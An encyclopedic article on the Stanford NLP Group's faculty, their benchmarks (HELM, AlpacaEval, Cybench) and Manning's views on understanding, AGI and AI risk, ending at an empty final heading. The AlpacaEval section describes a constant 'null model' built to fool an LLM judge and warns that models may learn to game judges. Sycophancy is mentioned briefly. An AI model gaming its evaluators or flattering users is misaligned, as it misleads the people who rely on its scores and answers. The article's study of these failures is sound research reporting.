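# The Stanford NLP Group's faculty and their positions on language models and risk

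## Who the faculty are and how the group has been led

The Stanford Natural Language Processing Group works on computer systems for human language. Christopher Manning, a linguist and computer scientist, founded it at the turn of the century, and it is now one of the best-known academic groups in its field. Eight professors form its core. Several have influenced how researchers build, name and test language models, and several have spoken publicly about whether those models understand anything and whether AI endangers humanity. The group has no collective position on these questions.

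Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. A language model learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write, and act through software tools. Stanford researchers introduced the wider term "foundation model" in 2021 for any model that learns from broad data and that people then adapt to many tasks; large language models are the most familiar kind. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some arguments about that risk involve a singularity, a hypothesised point at which AI improves itself so fast that people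 can no longer predict or control the result.

### Founding and membership

Stanford had language researchers long before the Stanford NLP Group existed. The first, Joyce Friedman, joined the Computer Science Department when it opened in 1965. Roger Schank followed in 1968 and Terry Winograd in 1973. Winograd had written SHRDLU, a program that could follow English instructions about a simulated world of toy blocks, but he lost faith in the rule-based AI he had been trained in and had left the field by about 1984. For the next fifteen years, according to the group, the university had no research on speech or NLP, although some Stanford students wrote dissertations on language at nearby laboratories such as Xerox PARC.

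Manning ended the gap when he returned to Stanford as an assistant professor in September 1999. He had earned his doctorate in linguistics there in 1994, then taught at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Sydney. These dates come from the Stanford NLP Group's *Bios for Christopher Manning*, a running file of the notes he has supplied for talks and web pages. According to a bio from 2000, he was then the only professor at Stanford with appointments in both Computer Science and Linguistics. The group gives 2000 as its founding date but starts its research timeline in 1999, probably because Manning arrived that autumn.

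Dan Jurafsky joined in 2004 and Percy Liang in 2012. By 2025 the core faculty, meaning the professors the group lists as its own, also included Christopher Potts, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Monica Lam, Diyi Yang and Yejin Choi. Affiliated faculty have looser ties to the group.

Three of the eight have ties to Linguistics. Manning's chair, the Thomas M. Siebel Professorship in Machine Learning, spans Linguistics and Computer Science, and he works on language understanding, large pre-trained models and languages for which little digital text exists. Jurafsky is a linguist who also holds an appointment in Computer Science. His earlier research was on the rhythm and melody of speech and on semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. In May 2026 he, Liang and others wrote a Stanford HAI article on racial bias in AI hiring tools. Potts is a professor of Linguistics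 and, by courtesy, of Computer Science (Potts, 2025, *Curriculum Vitae*). Much of his current research concerns what goes on inside language models. His 2026 studies include one on why larger models learn more and another on whether models consistently encode the current year (Potts, *Papers*).

The other five belong to Computer Science. Liang, who has a courtesy appointment in Statistics, wants to know what foundation models make possible and how to build them from first principles. On his web page, *Percy Liang*, he asks whether researchers can use them to simulate societies. Hashimoto studies how to train and evaluate language models. Lam worked on compilers, the programs that translate code into a form machines can run, before turning to language, and now builds conversational assistants. Yang combines NLP with computational social science, the use of computing to study social behaviour.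 Choi arrived in January 2025 to explore small language models, which she hopes can reason as well as much larger ones. Her other main interests, according to The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stanford’s most influential AI figures of 2025*, include pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reflect many people's values instead of a single set.

The eight are more closely related academically than this spread of topics suggests. Manning taught Dan Klein, who taught Liang, and Hashimoto spent a formative postdoctoral period with Liang. These three core faculty therefore share a lineage that goes back through Manning's adviser, Joan Bresnan, to Noam Chomsky. Jurafsky, Yang and Choi all descend from Schank through different advisers, and Schank's adviser was also a linguist. Potts comes from a third line of linguists. Only Lam, as far as the Stanford NLP Group can tell, has no linguist among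 her academic ancestors. This background may be one reason the group has commented so much on whether a language model understands what it writes.

### Leadership, and the bodies around the group

The Stanford NLP Group's description of itself names no director, and the professors seem to run the group together. Its history presents Manning as the founder and the others in order of arrival. Apart from Manning, the nearest thing to a current head is Jurafsky, who in recent years has informally taken on what the group calls "the central role" in maintaining its culture. That culture includes a deliberate mixing of departments. Computer scientists outnumber everyone else, but linguists, psychologists and education researchers belong to the same group and have equal status in it, which the group considers rare at other universities.

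Manning's own role changed in 2026. On the Stanford NLP Group's *Christopher Manning* page, last revised on 28 June 2026, he writes that he is "not taking on new students". He had taught the group's main course on deep learning for language nearly every year from 2000 to 2024, and hundreds of thousands of people have watched the recordings. On 1 October 2026, the government of South Australia appointed him one of three commissioners of a Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence, a formal public inquiry. The chair is Iain Ross, an economist and former judge, and the third commissioner is Kate Pounder, who once ran Australia's main technology industry body. They will examine what AI means for the state's schools, jobs, economy, regulation and public services, and expect to report in mid-2027.

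The appointment gives Manning a direct part in advising a government, so his opinions about AI now matter outside academia. *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026), from South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet, misleadingly calls him "the lead AI researcher at Stanford University". He doesn't claim that title on his own page, and he had stopped running Stanford's AI laboratory more than a year before the announcement.

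That laboratory, the Stanford AI Lab (SAIL), is larger and older than the NLP group, which is part of it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, set it up in 1963. Manning succeeded Fei-Fei Li as its director in 2018 and held the post until early 2025. On 5 February 2025 the Stanford AI Lab (2025) thanked him and welcomed his successor, Carlos Guestrin, a machine learning researcher who is not among the NLP group's core faculty. The laboratory also became a joint one, under both the Computer Science Department and the Institute for Human-Centered AI, as Stanford HAI announced later that month in *Carlos Guestrin Named Director of Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL)* (2025). Neither change altered the NLP group's membership or gave it a new head.

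Manning co-founded the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which dates from 2019 and covers research, teaching and policy across the university. He served as an associate director, though it is slightly unclear whether he still does. Stanford HAI's *Christopher Manning* profile gives him that title, but the biography beneath it also lists him as director of the AI Lab, which is out of date. His own page is more recent and therefore more reliable. In its March and June 2026 versions, he describes himself only as a co-founder and Senior Fellow.

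Liang directs the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which has close ties to the NLP group but a broader membership. He led the 2021 report that introduced the term "foundation model", with contributors from across Stanford. He is also a Senior Fellow at HAI. These overlaps make it easy to attribute another body's work or opinions to the NLP group, or to mistake a statement by Manning as director of the AI Lab for one on behalf of the NLP group.

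### Research and growth

The Stanford NLP Group divides its research history into three eras. In the statistical era, which began in 1999, members worked on parsing, the recovery of a sentence's grammatical structure. One of their tools was the probabilistic context-free grammar, which gives each grammatical rule a probability so that a parser can choose the most probable analysis of a sentence. After 2005 they also worked more on meaning, for example on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The second era began around 2010, when members were early to adopt neural networks, which learn their own internal representations from examples. They developed word vectors, lists of numbers that place words of similar use close together, and worked on machine translation, sentiment analysis and question answering. They also built influential benchmark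 datasets, including SQuAD, a test of question answering. Most of this research still addressed one language problem at a time. Since 2021, in the foundation model era, members have mostly studied single models that can handle many problems. They have worked on Direct Preference Optimization, a way to adjust a model directly on pairs of answers that people have ranked; Alpaca, an approach to gathering the data that teaches a model to follow instructions; and HELM, a framework for evaluating models. They have also studied failures such as false statements, demographic stereotypes and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards.

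Membership grew along with the field. The group estimates that it had fewer than ten people in its earliest years and stayed in the teens until about 2010. It now has more than 100 students, postdocs, staff and faculty. The core faculty grew from one professor in 2000 to three in 2012 and eight in 2025. Most of the professors therefore joined the core faculty after neural methods had become dominant, and only Manning and Jurafsky were there for the statistical work of the group's first decade.

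### Commercial ties

Some of the professors who comment on AI in public also have business interests in it, and Manning's are the most extensive. He is a general partner at AIX Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. His biographical notes describe him as an investment partner in 2024 and a general partner in 2025. The firm's newsroom lists an undated *Wall Street Journal* story under a headline announcing that he had taken leave from Stanford to work for the firm. His Stanford page does not mention any leave, and he remains a professor there. The firm's profile of him, *Christopher Manning*, also includes advisory roles at Eloquent Labs, Lilt and Forethought.ai, but it still gives his old Stanford posts, so the advisory roles may be out of date too.

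He also works with Moonlake AI, a startup that makes world models, which are systems that predict how an environment will change after an action. His exact position there is uncertain. The host of Latent Space's *Moonlake*, an April 2026 podcast episode, introduced him and Fan-yun Sun as the company's "two leads", and a heading in the transcript groups them as founders, but in the conversation Sun names someone else as co-founder. *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's trade magazine Information Age, instead describes Manning as a distinguished member of Moonlake's technical staff. On the podcast he defended the company's bet that a model needs symbolic structure, and not only more video data, to understand cause and effect, a scientific argument that also fits his commercial interest.

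Liang has co-founded two companies, Together AI and Simile AI, as well as Marin, an effort to build frontier models fully in the open. All three appear in Common Crawl's *Percy Liang*, a profile by the non-profit web archive, which he advises. Together AI sells computing power and access to open models, so Liang has a stake in a company that supplies the kind of system his academic work evaluates. Simile is more closely tied to his research, as it grew out of a 2023 project in which Joon Sung Park, with Liang and Michael Bernstein, populated a virtual town with AI agents that could remember, plan and interact. Park, now Simile's chief executive, calls Liang a co-founder in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*. Simile's *The Simulation Company* describes its service as an AI simulation of society, with agents modelled on real people, that lets customers try out a product or policy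 before they launch it. Simile announced a $100 million funding round in February 2026. By July it had announced more than $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *The Human Layer of AI*, a post by Bain Capital Ventures, one of its investors.

Potts writes with Moritz Sudhof for the blog of Bigspin, an AI company. Their 2026 posts, which Potts lists in *Curios*, are about the cost of using language models. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small unit of text. One post discusses how much less users now get from each token, and another examines a sudden "tokenflation" in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model.

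## How the faculty evaluate language models

Much of the faculty's influence on the field comes from how they have tested language models. Liang and Hashimoto have done most of this work, usually with students and often through CRFM, the centre that Liang directs. Yang has worked with Hashimoto on slower studies that rely on human experts. Most of the methods date from 2022 to 2024, and the early scores are for models that are now long out of date.

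### HELM

Before 2022, each developer chose which benchmarks to report, and the choices rarely matched. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) compiled the existing results in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) and found that the average model had been evaluated on only 17.9% of the 16 core tests they planned to use. The original papers on two prominent models, Google's T5 and one from Anthropic, had no datasets in common. They then ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same tests with the same prompts, which raised the coverage to 96.0%. Manning and Hashimoto are among the paper's 50 authors.

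A HELM score combines a scenario, a prompting method and a metric. The scenario is a use for a model, which HELM represents as a list of questions with reference answers. The prompting method gets a general text predictor to attempt the task, typically by showing it five solved examples before each new question. The metric grades the model's answers. One scenario consists of anatomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. One of the questions is which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The prompt contains the solved examples, then the question and its four options, and the model replies with a letter. It earns a point if the letter stands for "homeostasis", and its average over all the questions is its accuracy on that scenario.

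"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" uses seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to changes such as typos, fairness when the dialect changes, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of these metrics with 16 scenarios. They added 26 narrower scenarios on topics such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text, for 42 in all. The commercial models cost $38,001 to run, and the open ones took about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

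The extra metrics revealed problems that accuracy alone would have missed. A model from Microsoft and NVIDIA came third on a test of questions about stories, with 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the researchers altered the text. On a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common prejudices.

Scores also depended heavily on the format of the prompt. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% on a commonsense test when each possible answer appeared in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the options appeared together as in an exam. Using the same format for every model makes scores comparable, but Liang and his co-authors acknowledged that it can still suit some models better than others. Developers kept using their own formats. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024)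 cites Google's launch of Gemini Ultra as an example of a headline MMLU score that relied on non-standard prompting.

#### From many scores to one ranking

HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats in each scenario, averaged over all scenarios. This avoids adding up metrics that use different scales. However, *InstructEval* (2023) points out that it hides the size of the differences between models, since a narrow win counts as much as a large one. A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

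If model A beats model B on three scenarios out of five, A has a mean win rate of 0.6 and B has 0.4. Adding a third model, C, can reverse this ranking even if A's and B's answers stay the same. This happens if C is slightly worse than B on every scenario but still beats A on the two where B does. A then beats both other models on three scenarios and neither on the other two, so it stays at 0.6. B beats one model on three scenarios and both on two, so it rises to 0.7.

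*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, a 2023 IBM study by Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, found that the top two models on the HELM leaderboard, from OpenAI and Cohere, swapped places depending on whether a smaller Cohere model was in the comparison. The researchers add that such swaps should be common, because companies tend to release a model in several sizes and the smaller versions score lower than the larger one on nearly every scenario. An equally reasonable set of 16 scenarios would quite probably have produced a different winner, but the number of questions was more than sufficient for a rough ranking. Their procedure cut the computation by up to 200 times with only small changes in rank, and HELM adopted it.

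#### Later versions

*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), the first major revision, was much lighter. It kept only tests of capability and added medicine, law and translation. It dropped calibration because the probabilities of many newer commercial models were no longer available, and it dropped robustness and fairness because they had tracked accuracy closely. The second cut was sensible on average, but it meant the benchmark could not catch another collapse like the one on the story questions. The rankings also partly reflected how well models followed formatting instructions, which is why GPT-4 Turbo finished below GPT-4. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, provided the credits for running all the open models.

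Other versions covered what HELM Lite left out. *VHELM* (2024) compared 22 models that handle images and text on nine aspects of performance. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on five safety benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. *HELM Capabilities* later used harder general tests, including graduate-level science and olympiad mathematics.

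Two leaderboards appeared in 2025, one for very long inputs and one for Arabic. Stanford CRFM (2025) summarised both with a plain mean score. On long inputs, the best result on one retrieval task was only 0.256, even though the task is computationally simple. The Arabic leaderboard was a collaboration with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first. HELM publishes every prompt and response, so outsiders can check that result, but the choice of tests still deserves some caution.

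A mean score does not change when a new model joins the pool, which fixes the worst fault of the win rate, but it can still hide a serious weakness. *Position* (2026) re-ranked the 22 models on HELM Capabilities by their weakest results, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from fifth to twelfth because it scored 0.28 in mathematics. On HELM Lite, with 54 models, the top five by average and the top five by weakest result shared no models. The older tests also left little room to measure improvement, with top scores of 0.96 on school mathematics and 0.97 on elementary science.

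Making test questions public can also make scores less reliable. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately overfitted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to HELM's public test questions. It scored 99.49% on the story questions, compared with 80.40% for the best model on the leaderboard. The experiment doesn't show that any developer cheated, but it means that a high score on a public test is weak evidence of a model's ability unless you know something about its training data.

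According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations, so they are no longer a guide to the newest models. Other researchers can still use the method because the code works and accepts notable new models and scenarios.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Stanford researchers have taken opposite sides on how abilities change as models grow. Liang and Hashimoto co-wrote *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), led by Jason Wei, then at Google. The paper defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as three-digit addition, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. If such jumps are real and nobody can predict them, a developer could train a larger model and get a dangerous ability without warning.

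Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, also at Stanford, replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric can create the jump. Many of the tasks used exact match, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then *p*¹⁰.

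| Accuracy per token | Exact-match accuracy | Average wrong tokens out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per token rises by less than a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.95, while exact-match accuracy rises more than fivefold. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand tries, so it will usually score zero on a hundred-question test and appear to lack the ability.

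Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. By choosing a strict metric, they produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it.

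This is strong evidence that many of the famous jumps came from the scoring, but it is a weaker reason for reassurance. The 2022 paper had already noted that exact match can disguise gradual progress, and for many purposes exact match is what matters, since a program with one wrong token may not run. A smooth curve also helps with forecasting only if someone finds the right one in advance. In 2024 Schaeffer, Koyejo and others found that performance on multiple-choice tests remains hard to predict because it depends on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers offered. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported the same year that, even under smooth metrics, some abilities appear only once a model's training loss (its average error at predicting text) falls below a threshold. Few researchers would now infer a sudden change inside a model from an exact-match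 curve alone, but users can still see a sudden change in what a model can do for them.

### AlpacaEval

Exact match is useless for a request such as "help me write a speech", which has many good answers. AlpacaEval, which Hashimoto, Liang and their students released in 2023, uses another language model as the judge. The tested model answers 805 instructions, and the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Because the baseline is fixed, this win rate, unlike HELM's, does not depend on which other models are tested.

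AlpacaEval's judge favoured long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Yann Dubois, Balázs Galambosi, Liang and Hashimoto asked a single model to be either brief or wordy, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's answer, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the same model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

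The regression corrects only for the bias its designers knew about. Later in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that returned the same text for every instruction, written to confuse the judge. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. No honest developer would submit a model like this, but a model trained hard to score well with a judge might learn milder versions of the same trick.

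RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, part of an online course on training models with human feedback, lists AlpacaEval among the standard tests from the period when evaluation moved to open-ended questions. Frontier evaluation has since shifted towards agents that carry out tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Evaluators still use models as judges, and one of the five tests in HELM Capabilities depends on this method.

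### Cybench

Andy Zhang, Neil Perry and colleagues, including Liang, introduced Cybench in 2024 to test agents on 40 tasks from four professional security competitions. In each task, the agent analyses a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string, called a flag. A program can check the submitted flag without a judge.

The most useful part of the design is its measure of difficulty, which is the time the fastest human team took to solve each task in the original competition. These times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours, and they show roughly what level of skill a score represents, which a percentage alone does not. In the first round of tests, without extra guidance, models solved only tasks that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less. The measure is still approximate, because teams choose which tasks to attempt first and people and models don't find the same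 things hard.

Developers soon adopted Cybench. Anthropic and xAI have reported results in the safety documents that accompany their models, and the British and American government AI institutes used it in joint pre-release tests. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the Cybench tasks Anthropic ran when given 30 attempts at each, and had described its existing cyber evaluations as saturated. Cybench can still show that a weaker model lacks the skills it tests, but it can't rank the strongest models or measure how far their abilities exceed its hardest task. A perfect score also doesn't establish that a model could attack a defended network, because every competition task was designed to have a solution.

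### Research ideas, before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested whether a model could come up with research ideas as good as an expert's. They had 49 NLP researchers each write a proposal, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing wouldn't reveal the author, and 79 experts reviewed them blind. The model's ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' scored 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the study was too small to establish whether they were less feasible.

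The result attracted a lot of attention but had obvious limits. Most of the experts had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they rated it as ordinary by their own standards. Only about 200 of the model's 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct. Most importantly, the reviewers were judging proposals, and nobody yet knew whether any of them would work.

The same three researchers tested that in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality). The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas finished ahead on several measures. With only 43 projects, the final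 ranking is less certain than the larger drop in the model's scores. Still, the study is good evidence that expert reviewers had overrated the model's proposals, and it casts doubt on any evaluation that judges ideas only by how good they sound.

Both studies measured a model from 2024, so they don't show how today's models compare with experts. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang, Hashimoto, Choi and others automated the second step by having a system run experiments on its own ideas and use the results to search for better ones. The system found a training method that scored 69.4% on a task where the standard method scored 48.0%. This approach works when experiments require few resources and success can be measured with a number, which is true of some machine learning research and much less research in other fields.

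### Manning on what benchmarks miss

Manning has doubts about how far benchmarks can go in evaluating language models. On the Latent Space podcast in April 2026, he recalled that good benchmarks had seemed easy to build when the task was answering questions from documents or solving small problems in logic and mathematics. People now want advice on questions such as which backpack to take to Europe next month, and he said it is "not so easy to come up with a benchmark" for that. He made the same point about game design, Moonlake AI's first market. Success there means a designer can produce what they imagine in a reasonable time, which he called "a very hard thing to turn into a benchmark". He expects people to try different models and keep the one they find useful.

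HELM's history mostly supports him. Its core scenarios are the component tasks he described, and in 2023 its creators listed open-ended instructions and extended dialogue among the things HELM Lite did not measure. Cybench can score a long and difficult task, but only because a flag is either right or wrong, and a backpack recommendation can't be checked that way. AlpacaEval comes closer because its judge could compare two replies about backpacks, but it would measure only which reply reads better to the judge, before anyone has bought or carried the bag.

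The research idea studies are the best counterexample. "Is this a good idea?" is at least as vague a question as "is this a good backpack?", yet Si, Yang and Hashimoto measured it by having people act on the ideas and comparing the outcomes. One could test Manning's own game design example in a similar way, by giving designers a fixed time with different tools and asking how close each came to what they wanted. The obstacle is the amount of skilled work. One comparison took 43 researchers more than 100 hours each, and there were newer models by the time it was finished. Manning is right if a benchmark has to take little work and be repeatable, as HELM was, but his examples don't show that the outcomes can't be measured.

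Under his alternative, letting users decide, people can stay with a model that pleases them without helping them much. These methods help to expose that weakness, since they show that a judge can prefer an answer because it is longer and that experts can prefer an idea that later disappoints. Yang raised a similar concern in *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* (Lynch, 2025). Citing sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree, she argued that developers should look beyond short-term satisfaction to users' "long-term development and well-being". Testing for that would mean following the same people for months, and none of the methods described here does so.

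## Manning on understanding, AGI and existential risk

In *Large Language Models in 2025*, the slides for a Stanford workshop talk that February, Manning (2025) warned against treating language models as magical. He pointed out that a model can imitate Warren Buffett, but that doesn't mean its investment advice will be any good. He also thought it "a huge mistake" to decide that the models are useless. On risk, he similarly rejects predictions that AI will soon escape human control but expects it to cause serious social trouble. Both views draw on an older argument about whether a language model understands anything.

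### The octopus argument

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller published the best-known case against machine understanding in 2020. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023) retells their thought experiment, in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and eventually it predicts B's replies well enough to impersonate B. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

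Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. A model trained only on text has access to the expressions but not the intentions, so they concluded that it cannot learn the relation between the two, however much text it is trained on. Bender also considers this a practical problem because people readily imagine a mind behind fluent text, and companies design chatbots in ways that encourage this.

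Manning starts from a broader definition of meaning. *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (Manning, 2022), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, draws on distributional semantics, the theory that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears. (Weil credits him with proposing the term, but the idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s.) He treats meaning as a network of connections between a word and objects or other words. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. The word means something to a person who knows only that a shehnai resembles an oboe, though it means more to someone who has held one and heard it played. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and a language model has some. Manning told Weil that requiring words to refer to things in the world was "a narrow position", but when she asked how he defined meaning, he admitted that he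 found it difficult.

Manning and Bender debated this in front of a conference audience in July 2022. Bender said that children learn language through their relationships with caregivers. Manning compared the process to self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own input. He accepted that faces and gestures add information to a conversation, but called it "marginal". Their field was also divided. In the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Julian Michael and colleagues ran the same year, 51% of 480 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

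The octopus story contains a prediction about behaviour that now looks wrong. Current models can give sensible advice about bears, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, judged them "far more grounded than critics expected". The octopus was also never a close match for a real model, because it overheard two people chatting, while a language model learns from a large part of the internet, where plenty of people have written about bears. Many recent models also learn from images and human feedback, so they are not the text-only systems Bender and Koller had in mind.

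Their conceptual claim is harder to test. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, good advice can't prove that a model means what it writes. Manning's account is more useful for predicting what a model can do, because it allows for partial understanding, but as a philosophical argument it convinces only people who already accept his definition.

### The disagreement with LeCun

Manning also disagrees with Yann LeCun, a friend and a pioneer of neural networks, about the role of language in intelligence. In April 2026, he told Latent Space that LeCun thinks intelligence is basically visual and language is a low-bandwidth way for people to send each other messages. Manning countered that chimpanzees see well, have better short-term memory than people, can plan and can make simple tools, yet humans are far ahead of them in what they understand and build. He attributes the difference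 to language, which gave people symbols to reason with. Borrowing a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he calls language a "cognitive tool", like mathematics and programming languages.

Manning and LeCun also disagree about whether a language model can contain a consistent picture of the world. LeCun argues that it can't, because it produces one token after another. Manning isn't convinced, because the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, all work together and could plausibly form a joint model of the world even though the output is sequential. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, learns to predict an abstract representation of missing input instead of the exact pixels or words. Manning considers it a reasonable research bet that nobody has yet shown to be the best one.

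The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that language adds a great deal to an animal that can already see, remember and plan, but much weaker evidence about a system that begins with language and lacks those abilities. Thorbecke makes a related point about Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and is a favourite example of people who think language is the best path to machine intelligence. Keller's breakthrough came when her teacher spelled "water" into her palm while she felt water running over her hand, so she connected a word to a sensation. Manning would probably agree, since he told the podcast that language was "clearly not the whole world".

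### What Manning thinks AGI still needs

Manning's doubts about AGI come partly from a distinction between knowledge and intelligence. In 2020 he defined intelligence as the ability to learn and use a range of techniques to solve problems and achieve goals in an uncertain, changing world. A model can know far more facts than any person and still lack this ability. In his February 2025 slides he listed several breakthroughs that AI still needed: memory for particular events, deliberate reasoning about new problems, planning, better world models, and ways to learn from less data and use less power. An Nvidia H100 chip needs 700 watts, compared with about 17 for a human brain.

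He had been sceptical about predicted dates before then. In a 2023 question-and-answer session, according to a collection of his views by Buteau, he described confident predictions that AI would surpass people at almost every task by 2030 as "irrational exuberance", though he didn't rule out long-run progress. He still expects AI to be important. The last piece of advice in his 2025 slides was "However big you think AI is going to be, it is likely bigger!"

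### Regulation and containment

In early 2023 Manning told Weil that he favoured laws, which he called "the only effective way to constrain human behavior". He did not trust technology companies to police themselves and regarded their talk of ethical AI as an attempt to avoid legislation. But he saw almost no chance of sensible regulation soon, and thought China was doing more than the United States. He also opposed slowing the research, because he expected less scrupulous developers to continue.

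Manning didn't think governments could contain the technology as they had contained nuclear weapons. Few people know how to build a nuclear weapon, and building one takes a lot of infrastructure. By contrast, he said, anyone could spend about $12,000 on eight gaming graphics cards and a computer to run them, and start producing disinformation.

That comparison works for small models but much less well for the largest ones. According to figures in Manning's 2025 slides, Meta trained its biggest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100 chips for about two months, at a cost of roughly $25 million. A government could plausibly find and monitor a project of that size. Stopping the model from spreading is harder, since Meta let anyone download it. According to the same slides, America's leading AI companies were at most six months ahead of their rivals after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.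 Regulators might therefore be able to delay a dangerous capability, which is more than Manning's comparison allows, but they would struggle to confine it to a few countries.

### The quiet majority

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several of the field's most respected scientists signed it. Manning's response is best known through *Existential Risk?* (2023), in which Andrew Ng paraphrased it and agreed with him. In Ng's paraphrase, Manning said the AI community has a large, quiet majority that builds useful software, doesn't share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd", and believes the risks can be mitigated.

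This point has some merit. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that the familiar debate between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction leaves out many other positions. Signatures can also be a misleading guide to what people believe. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he signed the statement without believing that AI could cause human extinction. He had taken it to mean that AI deserved serious attention, like pandemics and nuclear war.

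Surveys support only part of Manning's claim. In the 2022 metasurvey, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Late in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. Most researchers were optimistic, as Manning said, but many of the optimists still saw a real possibility of disaster. Both surveys predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

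The belief that "the risks can be mitigated" could mean either that ordinary engineering will take care of the problem or that people could solve it with enough work. Many safety researchers do their work because they hold the second view.

Even a clear majority would be weak evidence about the risk itself. Building useful software teaches researchers a lot about current systems, but not necessarily how to forecast systems nobody has built. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, gives an example from his own career. In 2019, while at Google, he argued that OpenAI was being unreasonably cautious about GPT-2. GPT-2 did no damage, but he later concluded he had been right for the wrong reasons. The model was too weak to hurt anyone, and the people who worried about its successors had the better argument.

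### The narrow path

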